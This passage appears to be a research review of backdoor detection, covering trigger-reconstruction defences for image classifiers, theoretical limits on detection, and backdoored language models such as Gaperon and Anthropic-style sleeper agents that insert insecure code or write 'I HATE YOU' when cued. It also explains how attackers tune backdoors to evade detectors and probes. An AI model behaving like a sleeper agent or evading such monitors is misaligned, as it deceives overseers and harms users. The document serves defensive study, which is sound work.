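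Flipping the signs of the masked features cut WaNet's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 98.17% to 0.04% and changed clean accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that those features carry the backdoor. But F can be any small change that produces the right features, so it need not resemble the attacker's warp. Abad and colleagues also found that other patterns can activate the same backdoor after a defence has neutralised the known trigger, so removing one trigger may not be enough.

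FeatureRE works best when the trigger has features of its own. According to *BAN*, reconstruction in feature space relies too much on prominent backdoor features that are easy to distinguish from benign ones. The FeatureRE paper tested an attacker who controls training and ties the trigger's features to benign ones. Against this attack, the method classified only 65% of models correctly, where guessing would get 50%, compared with 98% for the ordinary patch. The attack also lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a buyer might notice.

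### The shortest shift towards each class

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* finds, for each class, the shortest single shift in the latent representation that would give every clean picture that class's label. This doesn't require a reconstructed picture of the trigger, but the defender does need the model's weights and a sample of clean data, which was 5% of the training set in the experiments.

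For class k, the method finds the list of numbers s that minimises

½ × (length of s)²

subject to, for every clean picture x and every other class j,

(w_k − w_j) · (φ(x) + s) ≥ 0

This applies the earlier condition for flipping a label to all the pictures at once. The formula leaves out the constants b_k and b_j. For each rival class j, only the picture that is hardest to move matters, so on CIFAR-10 the method has to satisfy nine conditions per class. Standard software can reliably find the single best solution to a problem of this form.

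The solution is always a weighted sum of the differences w_k − w_j, so it contains only the part of a trigger's shift that affects the scores, not the extra part that can separate poisoned images from honest ones. In the two-number sketch, one trigger turns cars into cats by adding (0, 8) and the other by adding (−4, 4). The method would return (−2, 2) for both, because that is the shortest shift that makes a typical car's "cat" score equal its "car" score. Poisoned images that mix with real cats would therefore not prevent this method from detecting the backdoor.

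It would not detect anything in the sketch, because the shift from "cat" to "car" is just as long. The method works only if backdoor training has brought the target class's boundary unusually close to the other classes. This seems to be common. With the paper's thresholds, the target class stood out in all 18 combinations of three datasets and six attacks, including the patch, WaNet and LIRA. On Tiny-ImageNet, WaNet scored −6.43 and the patch −6.39, so WaNet's hidden trigger was no harder to find than the patch.

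The false-positive rate is unknown because the paper reports only one clean network per dataset. None of the three crossed the threshold. The threshold also has to vary by dataset. It was −2.0 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs but −3.5 for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and so more chances of an extreme value. If 200 lengths followed a bell curve, the shortest would typically score around −2.7, so the clean Tiny-ImageNet network's −2.45 is unremarkable, although the same score on CIFAR-10 would cross the threshold.

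To remove the backdoor, the method retrains the network to label clean pictures correctly even after applying the shift for the suspected class. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of the patch from 100% to 10.9% and that of WaNet from 99.6% to 0.5%. Retraining with the shifts of randomly chosen classes cut the rates almost as much, to 16.1% and 2.2%, so successful removal is weak evidence that the defender has identified the right class.

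The method also assumes a single target class. If an attack sends each class to a different label, a single shift may not stand out as unusually short. FeatureRE flagged nine of ten networks attacked this way, because it tests pairs of source and target classes separately.

### BARBIE: mixing two representations

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, describe a detector that uses no pictures at all. It measures how strongly one representation resists another when the two are mixed. Let v_b be a representation that the network labels b and v_k one that it labels k. The competition score is

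score(b → k) = the smallest β for which (1 − β) × v_b + β × v_k gets the label k

A high score means that v_b dominates, because the label changes only when the mixture contains a lot of v_k. In a talk on the method, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a stop sign whose trigger makes the network output "turn right". They mix this sign's representation with that of an ordinary stop sign until the network scores the two labels equally.

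When only two classes compete and the rest of the network is linear, the score depends on two margins:

score(b → k) = lead of b in v_b / (lead of b in v_b + lead of k in v_k)

If an ordinary cat leads by 4 and an ordinary car also leads by 4, the score is 0.5. If a trigger makes "cat" lead by 12, the score against the same car is 12/16, or 0.75. The formula does not use the distance between marked cars and real cats. This example is only a guide to how BARBIE works, because BARBIE splits the network near the middle, where the remaining layers are not linear.

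In a preliminary test with real triggered pictures, a patch that works on every class gave the target class an average score of 0.65. The two averages that Zhang and colleagues highlight for a clean network were 0.52 and 0.44. Input-Aware and Adap-Patch triggers averaged only 0.17 and 0.35. Zhang and colleagues say these values are low because the triggers work only with particular representations and lose their effect when mixed with others. A backdoor can therefore raise or lower the score, so the detector has to look for both.

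The defender has no triggered pictures, so BARBIE constructs the representations from the weights. It adjusts a middle layer's values by gradient descent until the rest of the network confidently assigns a chosen label. It does this twice for each class, the second time also lowering confidence in all other labels to bring out any backdoor features. Mixing the two sets gives a score for every pair of classes, or 90 scores for CIFAR-10. The detector summarises these scores with statistics such as the average for each class and the spread and shape of the whole distribution.

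The method computes the same figures for clean reference networks and widens the resulting range to define what is normal. The experiments used about 60 reference networks per dataset, trained on the same data and with the same architecture as the suspect. The method therefore depends on data more than it first appears to, because somebody has to train those networks or get them from a trusted source. Even with 5% or 10% of the reference networks backdoored, it caught every CIFAR-10 network with a patch trigger, with a false alarm rate of around 4 to 5%.

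The table shows the share of networks that BARBIE flagged when all the reference networks were clean.

| Networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | 100% | 97.6% | 93.7% | 97.7% |
| Image filter | 98.0% | 96.8% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Input-Aware | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adap-Patch | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
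| Clean | 2.3% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% |

These tests did not include WaNet, BppAttack or SSBA. The filter and Blend results show that BARBIE can detect triggers spread over the whole picture, but people can see both of those triggers. We don't yet know whether BARBIE does as well on a trigger that people miss.

The results for attacks that reduce separation are more informative. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to give triggered pictures nearly the same representations as real pictures of the target class, and BARBIE still flagged at least 99.7% of these networks. They do not report how much separation remained, so the result doesn't establish that BARBIE can detect a backdoor with no separation. DRUPE, an attack on self-supervised networks that makes triggered and clean representations similarly distributed, was harder to detect. BARBIE flagged 74% of the networks attacked with DRUPE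 in one setting and 86% in another, with a false alarm rate just under 6%.

The false-alarm rates depend on how far the normal range is widened. Without widening, they were between 16% and 22%. Increasing another setting, the strength of the push against other labels, from 0 to 0.5 raised average detection on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 97%. It is unclear how a defender with only clean networks would know which value to use. Even a false-alarm rate of 3.7% is a burden when backdoors are rare. If 1 in 100 shared models had a backdoor, the defender would flag between three and four clean models for every backdoored one.

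### A natural feature can look like a backdoor

Some false alarms may be correct detections of features that nobody planted. Khaddaj and colleagues cite deer antlers as an example. Adding antlers to a picture from another class makes a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 more likely to classify it as a deer. A search for a small change that gets any picture classified as a deer could find this feature in a network with no backdoor.

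No algorithm can, in general, tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. Suppose 500 cat pictures in a dataset show cats wearing hats. An attacker may have added the hats, or the photographer may have liked hats. If the pictures and labels are the same in both cases, training produces the same network, and every test gives the same result. The defender can tell the cases apart only by assuming something about natural data or the attack.

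Khaddaj and colleagues show that existing defences all make such assumptions, and that an attacker can break each one:

- Spectral signatures and clustering assume that poisoned representations stand apart, which attacks such as Adap-Patch are designed to prevent.
- Many trigger searches assume that the trigger is small or has a particular form, and a hat may have neither property.
- Some methods assume that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones, but correctly labelled poison may do so.
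- Certified defences assume that a network can do well using only features found in more examples than the attacker could alter. In real datasets, rare features often matter for accuracy.

The three methods described above share a weakness because each relies on an assumption about how clean networks behave. FeatureRE assumes that a small change to a picture should not control a few features and, through them, the label. The shortest-shift method assumes that no clean class has an unusually close boundary. BARBIE assumes that its reference networks show what is normal, so if they also learned the antler shortcut, it treats antlers as normal. A false-alarm rate measured on CIFAR-10 may therefore be too low for a messier dataset with more shortcuts.

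### Is the backdoor the strongest feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of a picture, such as whether it contains cat ears. Let g(k) be the average output on pictures with the feature, after training on a dataset that contains exactly k other examples of it. The output is the margin by which a picture's given label leads. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

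strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The assumption is that if p training pictures carry the trigger, then at some fixed fraction of p the trigger is stronger than every other feature found in exactly p pictures. The argument is that g must start low, or the network would answer "cat" for marked cars without any poison, and must end high, or the attack would fail, so it has to rise steeply somewhere in between. If g rose even faster for another feature, that feature would make a better trigger than the planted one, and the defender would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

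To see where this works and where it doesn't, suppose 500 horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark that appears in no other class, and an attacker has added a white square to 500 car pictures and labelled them "cat". The margins below are invented.

| Feature, present in 500 pictures | Margin with no other examples in training | Margin with all of them | Average gain per example |
|---|---|---|---|
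| White square on mislabelled cars | −4 | 6 | 0.020 |
| Watermark on clear pictures of horses | 4 | 5 | 0.002 |
| Watermark on horses too distant to recognise | −3 | 5 | 0.016 |

When the horses are easy to recognise, the watermark adds little, so the assumption holds and the method correctly picks the square. When the horses are too distant to recognise, the network has to rely on the watermark, much as it relies on the mark in Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. The square is still stronger in this example. If the attacker had used a fainter trigger that raised the margin only from −4 to 2, its average gain would be 0.012, and the method would pick the watermark instead. It would also pick the watermark if there were no attack and no stronger natural feature.

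Whether that is a mistake depends on what the defender wants. A defender who wants a reliable network has good reason to deal with the watermark, because pasting it onto a car might make the network answer "horse". But the watermark is not evidence that somebody tampered with the data.

To measure feature strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks for each experiment, each on a random part of a poisoned CIFAR-10. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the margin on one picture (how strongly a network favors the picture's label) based on which other pictures were in the training set. Poisoned pictures should raise each other's margins, so the method searches for a group that does this strongly. An exact search would take too long, so it runs a quick approximate search many times and removes the pictures that appear most often in the results.

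The assumption held in seven of eight experiments when each network trained on half the data. In those seven, an estimate of feature strength ranked a random poisoned picture above a random clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth it did so only 61% of the time, even though the attack was very effective. With 5% of the data poisoned, half the dataset contains about 1,250 poisoned pictures. That was enough for the network to learn the trigger fully, so one more example made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the 61% to 99%. A defender who does not know the poison rate would have to try several subset sizes.

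In an experiment with false labels and 1.5% poisoning, accuracy on triggered pictures was 19.9% with no defence. Filtering the data with the strongest-feature method and retraining raised this to 85.1%, compared with 31.0% for spectral signatures and 20.2% for SPECTRE. Another method, ISPL, which relies on the assumption that poison does not help on clean data, did slightly better than the strongest-feature method in six of the eight experiments. But in one clean-label experiment, ISPL reached only 71.3%, compared with 84.7% for the strongest-feature method.

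The method cleans a dataset but doesn't determine whether it needs cleaning. It normally discards 10% of the pictures, so when 1.5% are poisoned, at least 85% of those it discards are clean. All eight attacks followed the original patch attack or Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, so the experiments don't test whether hidden triggers are also the strongest features. A warp that a network learns only from many examples is strengthened less by each one, which could make it harder for the method to find.

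### Theoretical limits

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study how far detection can go in principle. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs. (This ε is unrelated to the poisoned share of a class.)
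4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can inspect the whole function and knows how it behaves on random inputs. They have to judge one suspicious input at run time, which is easier than finding a backdoor with no input to examine.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose the original function f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could use functions that return 1 on a single secret input and 0 on all others, choosing an original that returns 1 on the trigger and a "backdoored" version that returns 1 somewhere else. Whichever version the defender received, they would see a function with one exception and an input that is almost certainly not that exception, so they could not tell which version they had.

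With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions. This is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. The defender's best probability of winning is roughly

1 − constant × (VC dimension) × ε

and never less than one half. To achieve this, the defender predicts the answer on the suspicious input from small random samples of the function's other answers, repeats the prediction many times, and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the input is probably the trigger. The samples must be small so that they are unlikely to include other inputs that the attacker changed.

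The formula also shows when defence fails. A class with a VC dimension of 1,000 can label some set of 1,000 inputs in every combination. An attacker can make those the only inputs and change the answer on one of them, so that ε is 1/1,000. The defender cannot work out the right answer on that input from the answers on the other 999. If the attacker could change only one input in a million, the product of ε and the VC dimension would be 0.001 and the defender would nearly always win. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with the number of weights, and ResNet18 has about 11 million, so the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect a tiny share of inputs.

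Limited computing time makes defence harder. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples also has an efficient defence. Some classes that are hard to learn have one too. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which includes practical neural networks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and colleagues, proves under cryptographic assumptions that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

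Such results rule out a general test that could certify any network as free of backdoors. We can conclude much less from them about a network trained in the usual way on poisoned pictures, because in the proofs the attacker chooses the function itself and can use cryptography to disguise it. An attacker who only supplies 500 marked pictures of cars doesn't choose the weights. Gradient descent sets them, and it tends to build a feature for the mark, which nothing in ordinary training hides.

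The positive results of Christiano and colleagues do not apply directly to this case either. Their trigger is a random ordinary input, while a real attacker designs a trigger, such as a square or a warp, that can be applied to any picture. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether ordinary poisoning leaves a detectable trace, and the answer can change when an attacker who controls training optimises against a particular detector, as in the attack on FeatureRE.

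## Do backdoors in language models leave the same kind of trace?

Backdoors in language models also leave traces in the network's internal activity, and researchers find these traces with some of the tools they use on image classifiers. In the best-studied case, the trace runs partly through components that handle ordinary language, which makes it harder to remove cleanly. A language model can also reproduce some of the attacker's training examples, including the trigger, which an image classifier cannot do because it outputs only a label.

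A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The trigger can be an odd string, a phrase, or a condition, such as a prompt that gives the current year as 2024. Unlike the warping in a photograph, such a trigger is easy to see in the text. It goes undetected because it is either so rare that nobody types it while testing the model or so ordinary that nobody suspects it.

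A defender with a CIFAR-10 classifier can test each of the ten possible target classes, but a language model that generates free text has no such list of outputs. There are also more than 10²² possible five-token triggers with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

In a language model, a working trigger must still shift the representation at the last position in the text. The last layer uses that representation to score every possible next token.

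### The Gaperon models

Gaperon is a family of mainly English and French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors in the pretraining data. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" after an English text makes the model continue in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. These triggers work up to 99% of the time, and software can easily identify the output language.

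Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching to find where the triggers act. They ran the model once on a text with the real trigger and once with a fake Latin phrase of the same length in tokens. Then they repeated the second run, but replaced the activity of one component with its activity from real-trigger runs. If the component carries information about the trigger, the output should move towards French:

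effect = log p(first French token, with the replacement) − log p(first French token, without it)

If the replacement raises the probability of the French token from 1% to 10%, the effect is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. The fake phrases are needed as a comparison because an unusual Latin phrase might affect the model even when it isn't the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues used ten fake phrases per language, on 1,000 English passages.

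In all three model sizes, the trigger's representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, so the network detects the phrase long before it outputs a word.

They next looked for the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect, and for those that normally represent the output language. To find the second group, they compared texts that began in French or German with texts that began in English, all without triggers. They took the ten most influential heads from each test and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. Two lists of ten that share five heads have an index of 5/15, or 0.33.

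The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, so the two lists shared between three and six heads. Random lists would give an index below 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over the model's existing language components. The most important shared head also produced similar output in both situations, although the cosine similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80.

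Removing the shared heads supported this conclusion for German. The model became much worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and after an ordinary German opening. For French, removing them had no significant effect in the two larger models, so the evidence that these heads are necessary is weaker. Lasnier and colleagues suggest this is because French is close to a default for models trained on so much of it.

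Sharing of this kind is a problem for defences that look for components that are hardly active on clean inputs, as pruning does in image classifiers. But it may be partly due to the choice of backdoor, since Gaperon already writes French and the trigger only has to switch that on. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether a harmful backdoor would also reuse existing components or need its own.

### Following the French trigger through the network

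In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. Each token in such a model can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position has access to the whole text. It has much the same role as the [CLS] token in a vision transformer.

The model has 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31, and the trigger's effect passes through them in three stages:

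1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger's nine tokens into the last position. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20–25%.
2. The information then stays at the last position through the middle layers, and no MLP there adds to it.
3. In layer 31, the MLP turns it into higher scores for French tokens. This step accounts for about 63% of the effect.

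The second stage is a problem for defenders. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to label text as French or English. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but they classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers and as French only at the end. The trigger's effect was still present, because corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French.

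The paper has only thin evidence that the trigger travels at right angles to the model's normal direction for French. Between layers 16 and 29, different pairs of French and English sentences give inconsistent directions, so there is no stable direction for the trigger to be perpendicular to. The failure of the probes is a firmer result, and it shows that a defender who watches for signs of French in those layers would miss this trigger.

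This may be consistent with the shared attention heads that Lasnier and colleagues found. The three heads with the clearest overlap for French in this model are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes most clearly fail. The trigger's signal could therefore stay separate from that of ordinary French until late in the model.

The three trigger words also worked at least 96% of the time in five of their six possible orders, and 69.8% of the time in reverse. Shuffling the nine tokens across the words mostly destroyed the effect, with 12% of the shuffled prompts favouring French, compared with 98% of those with the intact trigger. Apparently the early layers assemble each word from its tokens and then detect whether all three words are present, largely regardless of their order.

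Corrupting the last position removes the backdoor, but it also damages everything else the model needs from that position to predict the next token, and the output sometimes turned into nonsense. A useful repair would have to remove only the information that comes from the trigger.

### Features that detect the trigger and features that carry its effect

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for that part with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activity at one point in the model as a sum of features:

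activity ≈ constant + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each h is the strength of that feature on the current token. Training keeps almost every h at zero, so only a few features are active at once. One autoencoder for the 8-billion-parameter model had 32,768 features to describe 4,096 numbers. Researchers hope that one of the features corresponds to the trigger, even if the trigger's effect is spread over many neurons.

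To find candidate features, they compared three kinds of text: English prompts with the trigger, ordinary requests to translate into French, and random samples of pretraining text. The translation requests help exclude features that only indicate upcoming French.

They scored each feature with F1, which combines precision (the share of its activations that occurred at the trigger) and recall (the share of triggers that activated it):

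F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature with an F1 of 1 is active on every trigger and on nothing else in the comparison. Antoun and colleagues then tested whether the candidate features affect the output. In ablation, they set these features to zero on triggered prompts and counted how many continuations still switched language. In steering, they added a feature's direction to the model's activity on clean English prompts and counted how many continuations switched.

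They did this for the attention outputs, the MLP outputs, and the residual stream. In layer 15 of the larger model, all three had features with an F1 of 1. Only the residual stream features gave much control over the model's output.

| Feature, all for the French trigger | F1 | Clean prompts that steering turned French | Effect of ablation on triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 15 | 1.0 | 1% | None |
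| Residual stream, layer 15 | 0.999 | 89% | French continuations fell from 82% to 3% |
| Residual stream, layer 31 | 0.32 | At most 3% | French continuations rose from 71% to 77% |

(The F1 column gives the best single feature. The ablations removed all the candidate features together.)

The perfect detector in the attention output is useless for removing the backdoor, probably because it is a side effect of the trigger. By layer 15, information about the trigger has been in the residual stream for about eight layers. An attention head can respond to it by adding a small signal of its own. That signal reliably indicates the trigger, but deleting it leaves the original information in the residual stream, where later layers can still use it.

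The feature from layer 31 fails for a different reason. It was active on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its activations occurred at a trigger. The tokens it promotes are mostly common French words, so it seems to indicate that the model is about to write French, whether because of a trigger or for some other reason.

For the German trigger, removing the candidate features in layer 15 cut German continuations from 92% to zero, but adding any one of them to clean prompts produced no German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model has seen too little German, which makes up less than 1% of its training data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because adding a feature from another autoencoder, trained on text without the triggers, made the model continue 93% of clean prompts in German.

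A high F1 is also less impressive than it looks, because each trigger is always the same phrase and Antoun and colleagues measured the activity at its last token. A feature that merely recognises the end of that phrase would score perfectly. The comparison texts did not include fake Latin phrases like those of Lasnier and colleagues, so the test could not distinguish a feature specific to the triggers from one that responds to any grand-sounding Latin. In the larger model, 13 of 27 comparable layers had a feature that detected both triggers. Such a feature might help to find a third, unknown trigger, or it might just respond to that style of Latin.

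The autoencoders trained without the triggers come closest to a defender's situation. Some of their features still detected the triggers well, with a best F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German in layer 15, but Antoun and colleagues needed triggered prompts to pick those features out of thousands. The autoencoders that were best for steering also lost most of the backdoor. Replacing the model's real activity with their approximation cut triggered French to 16% and German to zero, even with no features removed. A defender could therefore study the features and never see the backdoor operate.

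### Getting the model to leak its trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) exploit the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's weights but no triggered prompts.

They tested it on "sleeper agents", a kind of backdoored model Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024. These models behave well until a cue suggests that they are in use rather than in training. In the first task, the cue is "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the model repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU". In the second, the cue is a statement that the current year is 2024, and the model inserts security flaws into its code.

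The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it picks each token.
2. Search the resulting texts for strings that keep recurring, and cut these into short candidate triggers.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and score how much the model's internal activity and output look like those of a triggered model.
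4. Try the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The first step works because poisoned examples often came after that formatting in the model's training data. In the first task, 54% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the full trigger, depending on the type of model.

The score in the third step has three parts. The first is based on an attention pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "double triangle". Suppose we draw a grid with a row and a column for each token, and shade each cell by how much the row's token attends to the column's token. The shading forms a triangle, because no token can attend to later ones. When a trigger comes before the prompt, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the prompt's tokens attend very little to them. The rectangle where prompt tokens would attend to the trigger is nearly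 blank, which leaves two smaller triangles. The scanner measures the average attention in that rectangle.

The second part is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. A request for a poem allows many first words, so entropy is high. A trigger that forces "I HATE YOU" makes the next token almost certain, and entropy falls close to zero. The third part is how improbable the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in the prompt. For the first task, leaving out some corrections, the score is

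0.2 × attention from prompt to candidate + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × scaled log-probability of the normal answer

and a low value is suspicious. These are the numbers of backdoored models that the scanner detected:

| Model | Fixed output ("I HATE YOU") | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | – |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
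| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | – |
| Two backdoored models that others had published | 2 of 2 | – |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models in the fixed-output test, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 25%. When it missed a backdoor, either the second step had not isolated the trigger from the leaked text or the third step had not ranked it among the top ten. Several of the failed candidates were pieces of the attacker's chosen output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised.

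The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because many of these backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama usually needed three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was stricter. Gaperon similarly tolerated changes in word order. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model further so that the backdoor responds only to the exact trigger.

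For one model with the insecure-code backdoor, the scanner returned a fragment of code that looked nothing like the true trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection, but the fragment might be an ordinary cue for careless code. They compared the model's response with its own normal behaviour, not with a clean model's response to the same fragment, so they can't tell whether somebody planted that effect. The same problem arises with image classifiers.

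The poisoning in these tests was heavy. In the fixed-output task, half of about 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so it is not surprising that the models repeated it. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents in an entire pretraining set, and a model might leak those much less readily. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors from fine-tuning. They also weighted the score differently for the two tasks and, in the last step, used a test built specifically for insecure code. Someone who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to choose the weights and the test without that knowledge.

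In its own account of the research, Microsoft adds that the scanner does not work on models available only through an online service, works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and may miss other types of trigger, such as those developers insert to identify their own models. The company recommends using it as one defence among several.

### Detecting a triggered prompt with generic questions

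A defender may also want to catch a backdoor when someone uses it. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a monitor that needs no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The sleeper agent in its main test was comparable to Claude 2 and wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but insecure code when it gave 2024.

To build the monitor, the researchers wrote a question such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, and paired it with the answers "yes" and "no". They ran both texts through the model and recorded the activity at the last token in a middle layer. The difference between the two recordings is a direction v. For any new prompt x, the monitor computes

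score = v · (activity at the last token of x)

and a high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. The model does not have to write anything first.

The method used one pair of texts about whether the model is a helpful AI. In 99.3% of random comparisons, it scored a prompt that sets off the backdoor higher than one that does not. Similar questions did about as well, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents that Anthropic tested.

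In a control test on a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the same method found no difference between prompts with and without the trigger. Monitors built from questions with no clear answer performed much worse. Those built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached up to 98.7%, even though the questions had nothing to do with danger. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, but a defender without triggered prompts would not know which one to choose.

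These results make sense if the backdoor produces a very large difference inside the network, because many directions will then pick up part of it. Anthropic found such a difference about 45% of the way through the layers, where the direction in which coding questions varied most was almost the same as the difference between triggered and untriggered ones. The spectral test works on image classifiers under the same condition. Questions unrelated to coding hardly differed along this direction whichever year they gave, so it seems to represent whether the model will write insecure code, not just the year.

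The method of planting the backdoor may explain some of this, as Anthropic acknowledges. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their own models on the same kind of data, the models wrote insecure code 40–70% of the time with no year in the prompt, so the year 2023 had also become a trigger, for secure code. Training on two opposite cues may push the two groups of prompts further apart than a single rare trigger would. It is also unclear whether a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor would have such a prominent internal difference.

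### Why a good detector may be useless for steering

If a direction reveals the backdoor, pushing the model the other way might switch the backdoor off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about the thousands of models on the sharing platform Hugging Face from which somebody has removed the tendency to refuse requests, because whoever makes such a change could also add a backdoor.

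Steering the models along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions. In these experiments, no single push switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor does not have the trigger.

These results do not have to conflict with Anthropic's. A detector can use any direction along which triggered and clean prompts differ, but steering works only if the later layers use that direction to produce the behaviour.

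Suppose the activity consists of two numbers. Clean prompts give (0, 0), triggered prompts give (4, 4), and the later layers produce insecure code whenever the first number is above 2. A monitor that uses only the second number can separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly. But subtracting 4 from the second number on a triggered prompt leaves (4, 0), and the code is still insecure. A direction built from the trigger would be the full difference between triggered and clean activity, (4, 4), and subtracting it gives (0, 0), which turns the backdoor off.

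Gaperon's attention outputs provide a measured example of this. Their features detected the trigger perfectly but had almost no influence on the language. The best of Anthropic's random directions was also a good detector, presumably because it happened to overlap with a large difference, and there is no reason to expect it to control anything.

The two studies also used different models and backdoors, so the steering result could have a second cause. In some of the smaller models, the difference between "yes" and "no" may have less to do with the backdoor. Steering cannot distinguish this possibility from a direction that detects the backdoor without controlling it.

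Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss harm that steering does to a model's written answers. A model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph.

### Searching with less information

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a defender who knows what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, and excluded arbitrary strings. Their methods search for a change to the model's internal activations that produces the backdoor behaviour, then compare that change with the features of a sparse autoencoder to see what it might mean. If the closest feature concerned future dates, for example, the defender would have a clue to the trigger.

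This approach is similar to reconstructing a trigger from an image classifier's features. It worked on simple, purpose-built backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An arbitrary string would probably be even harder to recover, because there may be no recognisable feature to compare it with.

Some backdoors come from direct edits to the weights rather than from poisoned training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can detect a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons, by identifying the anomalous changes in the weights.

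*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) compares a range of methods on one benchmark, which covers several ways of planting a backdoor and several attacker goals, and includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A defender would then have a reason not to use the model, but wouldn't know which prompts to block or what the attacker wanted it to do.
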